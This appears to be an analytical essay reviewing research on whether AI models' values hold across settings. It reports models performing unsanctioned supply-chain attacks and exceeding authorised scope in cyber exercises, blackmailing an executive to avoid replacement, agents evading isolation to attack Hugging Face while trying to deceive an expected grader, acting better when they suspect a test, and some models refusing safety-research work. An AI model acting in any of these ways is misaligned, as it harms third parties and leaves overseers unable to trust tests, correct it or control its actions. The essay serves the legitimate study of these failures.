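Some of the best evidence that trained values carry over to new situations comes from experiments that gave models bad values. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for programming help with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions on other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. On a longer list of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

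The effect depended on what the flawed code implied about the assistant. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that training on secure code did not cause it, nor did training on insecure code with an educational purpose. In the educational version, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. So the model seems to have learned the character of an assistant that hides flaws from its user, and to have carried that character into conversations unrelated to code.

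Researchers disagree about what spread. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside the model that they linked to villainous characters in the text it had first learned from. When they strengthened this pattern, an ordinary model misbehaved. On their account, training on the bad code brings out a character that the model could already imitate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw the same spread in models that had never had safety training. On either account, something inside the model affects its conduct in many settings, which is roughly what it would mean for a value to belong to a model. It isn't hard to change, though, since a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

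Another of Betley and colleagues' models wrote flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase. About half of its answers to the open questions were hostile when the phrase was included, and almost none were when it was left out. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model. A value can therefore be in the weights but affect the model's behavior only in some settings.

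### Two models in one simulation

Researchers can also look for values that belong to a model by putting different models in the same setting. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in September 2026 with a simulated cyber exercise, and published the results as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. Although nobody had asked either model to do so, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

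The setting was the same, so the difference came from the models, though perhaps not entirely from their values. If Astra is better at hacking, it will complete more of the attacks it starts.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order, and OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The security company Socket presents OpenAI's figures alongside the independent findings in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

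| Percentage of runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack outside the exercise | 6.3 | 29.2 |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48 | 0 |

Astra's rate is 22.9 points above Sol's in one row and 48 points below it in the other, a reversal like that of the two tax models. The rows count different offences, so this isn't a clean interaction effect, but neither model is more law-abiding on both tests. Using either test to predict which model would be more law-abiding on the other would have given the wrong answer.

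Tests of cheating had similar results. The Decoder reports that AISI checked five models for forbidden shortcuts in cyber exercises. All five took some, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs depending on the model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate. But when AISI ran an exercise with real internet access in July 2026, a later model in the same family, Mythos 5, committed most of the violations. According to AISI, agents went beyond the limits 19 times in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so 17 times, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice, in one of its 35 runs (3%). If the runs were independent, a difference this large between the two models' rates would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

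AISI's choices made these actions possible. It had allowed live internet access without explicitly telling the agents how they could use it, as OpenAI notes. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that, with open access and the usual filters off, the attacks were "entirely unsurprising". That is fair about the exercise as a whole, but it doesn't explain why one model misbehaved about seven times as often as the other. Differences between models may appear especially when a rule is vague, because a clear prohibition can stop almost any model.

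### Values in ordinary conversation

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week of February 2025. They kept about 308,000 in which the answers involved some judgement, and used a Claude model to identify 3,307 values expressed in those answers. A few, such as helpfulness and professionalism, appeared in all sorts of conversations, but others depended on the topic. For example, Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events.

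This shows that the setting affects which values a model expresses, but it is weak evidence that the setting changes the model's values. A doctor whose values stay the same may talk about dosage to one patient and courage to another because the patients need different things. Claude's responses to users' values are more informative. Claude strongly supported those values in about 28% of conversations and strongly resisted them in about 3%, mostly when someone wanted something unethical. The support could be agreement or flattery. To tell these apart, researchers would have to send Claude the same request from users with opposite values.

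Huang and colleagues also found a few conversations in which Claude expressed values such as dominance and amorality. They suspected the users in those conversations had bypassed its safeguards. A developer's tests could easily miss behavior that rare.

### From talking to acting

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) tested models on 100 harmful tasks, both as chat requests and as jobs for an agent that operates a web browser. Models that refused in chat often attempted the tasks in the browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. The weights were the same in both settings, so the scaffold caused the difference. An instruction to help users verify answers also greatly changed Claude's replies, though it left GPT-4o's unchanged.

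One possible reason is that developers did most of their safety training on conversations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came close to testing this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and it also began to deceive people about its aims and sabotage safety research, much as the models trained on flawed code had turned hostile. After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in tests where it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

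Acting as an agent doesn't always make a model less safe. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models that AISI tested as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, though two Claude models often refused to help with safety work.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models can judge which actions would be acceptable for a robot. It draws partly on hospital records of injuries. With a set of written rules to follow, the best system matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time. But a model can pass such a test by saying the right thing, whether or not it would act that way when controlling a robot. The later ASIMOV-2.0 comes closer to testing action, using videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous and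 the model has to choose when to step in. It also tests whether models respect the limits of a particular robot's body, such as how much it can lift.

The results are worse when researchers look at what the systems do. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), Yin and colleagues gave household agents dangerous instructions in a simulated home. Even the most cautious agent refused only about 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. In *BadRobot* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found systems that declined a harmful request in words while still issuing the commands to carry it out, so the refusals they had learned did not carry over to their actions.

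Low rates of harm in robot tests can mislead too. Models fail at many ordinary robot tasks, so a robot that doesn't knock over a candle may have tried to knock it over and missed. Testers need to count attempts separately from successes. Otherwise, the robot will seem to become less safe as it becomes more able, even if it attempts harm no more often.

### When a model takes a situation for a test

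All these results except the conversations with Claude come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as a likely test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as hiding a mistake from a user. Its rate of covert actions across a wide range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often, in its reasoning before answering, that it was probably being tested.

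The researchers then edited the model's reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. The model took covert actions less often when it thought it was being tested and more often when it didn't. Some of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may therefore come from the model getting better at recognizing tests, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

Lynch and colleagues found a larger gap in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4, working for a fictional company, learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. When told to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested. If a model with these rates suspected a test in four out of five test runs, testers would measure a blackmail rate of 0.8 × 6.5%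 + 0.2 × 55.1%, or about 16%. After release, it might blackmail people in more than half of similar situations. This calculation assumes that suspecting a test causes the restraint, but the researchers didn't control what the model concluded, so the runs it judged real may have differed in other ways.

Training can strengthen this effect by accident. Großmann cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Hiding the tests would also be hard. AISI once placed an agent in a closed environment and tried to keep its surroundings anonymous, but the agent still identified AISI by name.

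A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cyber exercises. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it published harmful code that 15 outside machines installed. A model in a test has a reason to be careful if it expects a grade, but a reason to be careless if it thinks nobody can get hurt. When testers find that a model has recognised their test, they can't tell whether its score is too good or too bad until they learn which reason applies.

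### Agents among agents

Other agents are part of the setting too. Shen and colleagues (2026), the source of Großmann's example, found that organisations of agents did better than single agents at business but worse at ethics. They also tested these organisations on software projects. Dividing the work may partly explain the ethical lapses. If one agent writes a sales target, another writes the script and a third lists the customers, it may be that none of them detects that the plan is to frighten pensioners.

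A much larger group formed by accident in July 2026. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on cyber exercises and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

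Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the permitted way, which the designers estimate was true of 30–40% of the exercises. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the exercises. They did not submit these answers, because they had read about the exercise and concluded that a grader would check how they had got each one. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have passed at once. Instead, they spent days on ways to deceive the grader they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that grader worked. When METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader.

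The agents understood the rules. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task, and many wrote that it was out of scope. One agent acknowledged this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

That remark shows how much the other agents mattered. Agents called one another peers and wrote of helping the collective. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances because the results might help others. One agent asked the group about using somebody else's email account to ask a researcher for access to data. Another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first agent never sent the email, although the group was breaking into a company at about the same time. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

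These agents showed what look like values. They were generous, kept commitments and deferred to the group, all of which people would praise in a hospital team. The problem was that their group excluded Hugging Face's staff and customers and, in practice, the people at OpenAI. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain some of this, but METR did not investigate it.

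METR couldn't tell whether the group made its members behave worse, because it studied only agents that had found the messages, and many had found them while already looking for ways to cheat. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved an agent working alone, so an agent doesn't need a group to carry out this kind of attack. The best evidence that the group had an effect is how fast the attack spread. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined. Without the messages, the same agents could hardly have made the same choice on the same morning, though they might have made others as bad. To separate the group's effect from the agents' existing tendencies, researchers would have to run the same exercises in a secure simulation, with and without a way for the agents to communicate.

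METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, because there was far too much for people to read in six days. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR had little time to check the classification of motives, so the figure of 97 out of 100 is approximate.

### Unstable values or sensitive ones

Models could have stable values despite the evidence that their conduct changes with the setting, because the same value can lead to different conduct in different situations. A woman who would never steal takes one coat from a row of hooks and leaves the next, because the first is hers. We would doubt her honesty only if she also took other people's coats when nobody was looking, or an hour after someone last mentioned theft.

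Researchers could test whether a model has a stable value that is sensitive to context. They first state the value and list the features of a situation that should affect the model's behavior if it holds that value, such as whether a system's owner has given permission. They also list features that should not, such as the layout of the request. Then they change one feature at a time. If the model has such a value, its behavior will change with the features on the first list but not the second, and a rule that fits some of the situations will predict its behavior in new ones. If features on both lists change its behavior and no rule predicts what it will do next, it has no stable value of that kind.

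Evaluators need to list which features of a situation should affect a model's behavior, and which should not, before they test it, because almost any pattern looks principled afterwards. For example, a model that consistently followed the rule "behave well when someone may be watching" would be predictable but untrustworthy, so being watched belongs on the list of features that should not matter.

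Anthropic did something like this when it investigated its incidents. It went back to points in the records, edited what the model had seen, and reran the model many times. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. The results below show how often it acted against the company's system after each change.

| Change to what Opus 4.7 saw | Percentage of runs |
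|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67 |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23 |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0 |

Most of the behaviour that remained after the notice was reading rather than tampering. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further proof of this had no effect, but permission made a large difference. The model seems to hold respect for authorisation as a stable value but to be very careless about whether it has any, a question it raised in only 1.5% of the runs. The remedy for such a model would be to make it check for permission rather than to teach it that permission matters.

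Mythos 5 is harder to describe in this way. Evidence that the internet was real made it more likely to write, just before committing to its plan, that this might be so (88% of runs, up from about 11%), but it carried on in about 45% of runs either way. A plain statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet did stop it from publishing the code by its original route. So it may have a value that makes it hold back only when it is certain that the harm is real.

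Anthropic also found that a reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. A threshold doesn't explain the drop, because neither the rule nor the evidence changed in those three turns. The difference is the clearest sign in these experiments of an unstable value. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note (27% against 13%).

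Anthropic used the same method to compare models. It restarted several models from just before the harmful steps and recorded how often each declined to continue. The percentages are approximate.

| Model | Mythos 5's incident | Research model's incident | Opus 4.7's incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 0 | 48 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85 | 75 | 82 |

No single caution score for Opus 5 would be useful in all three cases, but one would work fairly well for Mythos 5.1, so how far a value can be separated from its setting may differ between models. However, each run lasted only one turn and began with a record of another model's misdeeds. In Anthropic's complete simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings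 were simulated, and Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to the real world.

Some apparent flaws of character can also disappear when the setting allows the model to give up. In another of the incidents, the research model lost its target halfway through and went looking for others. When Anthropic changed the model's instructions so that it could give up without a penalty, it gave up every time, within four turns of finding that the target was gone.

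A fuller test would combine such changes. It could vary five conditions: whether an agent has permission, whether it is alone or in a group, whether it has a way to give up, whether its surroundings look real or simulated, and whether it expects someone to read its record. Of the 32 possible combinations, researchers could use 24 to find a rule for a model's conduct and see whether it predicts the other eight. They would still learn only about the features they had thought to vary. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never given a model a cyber exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.
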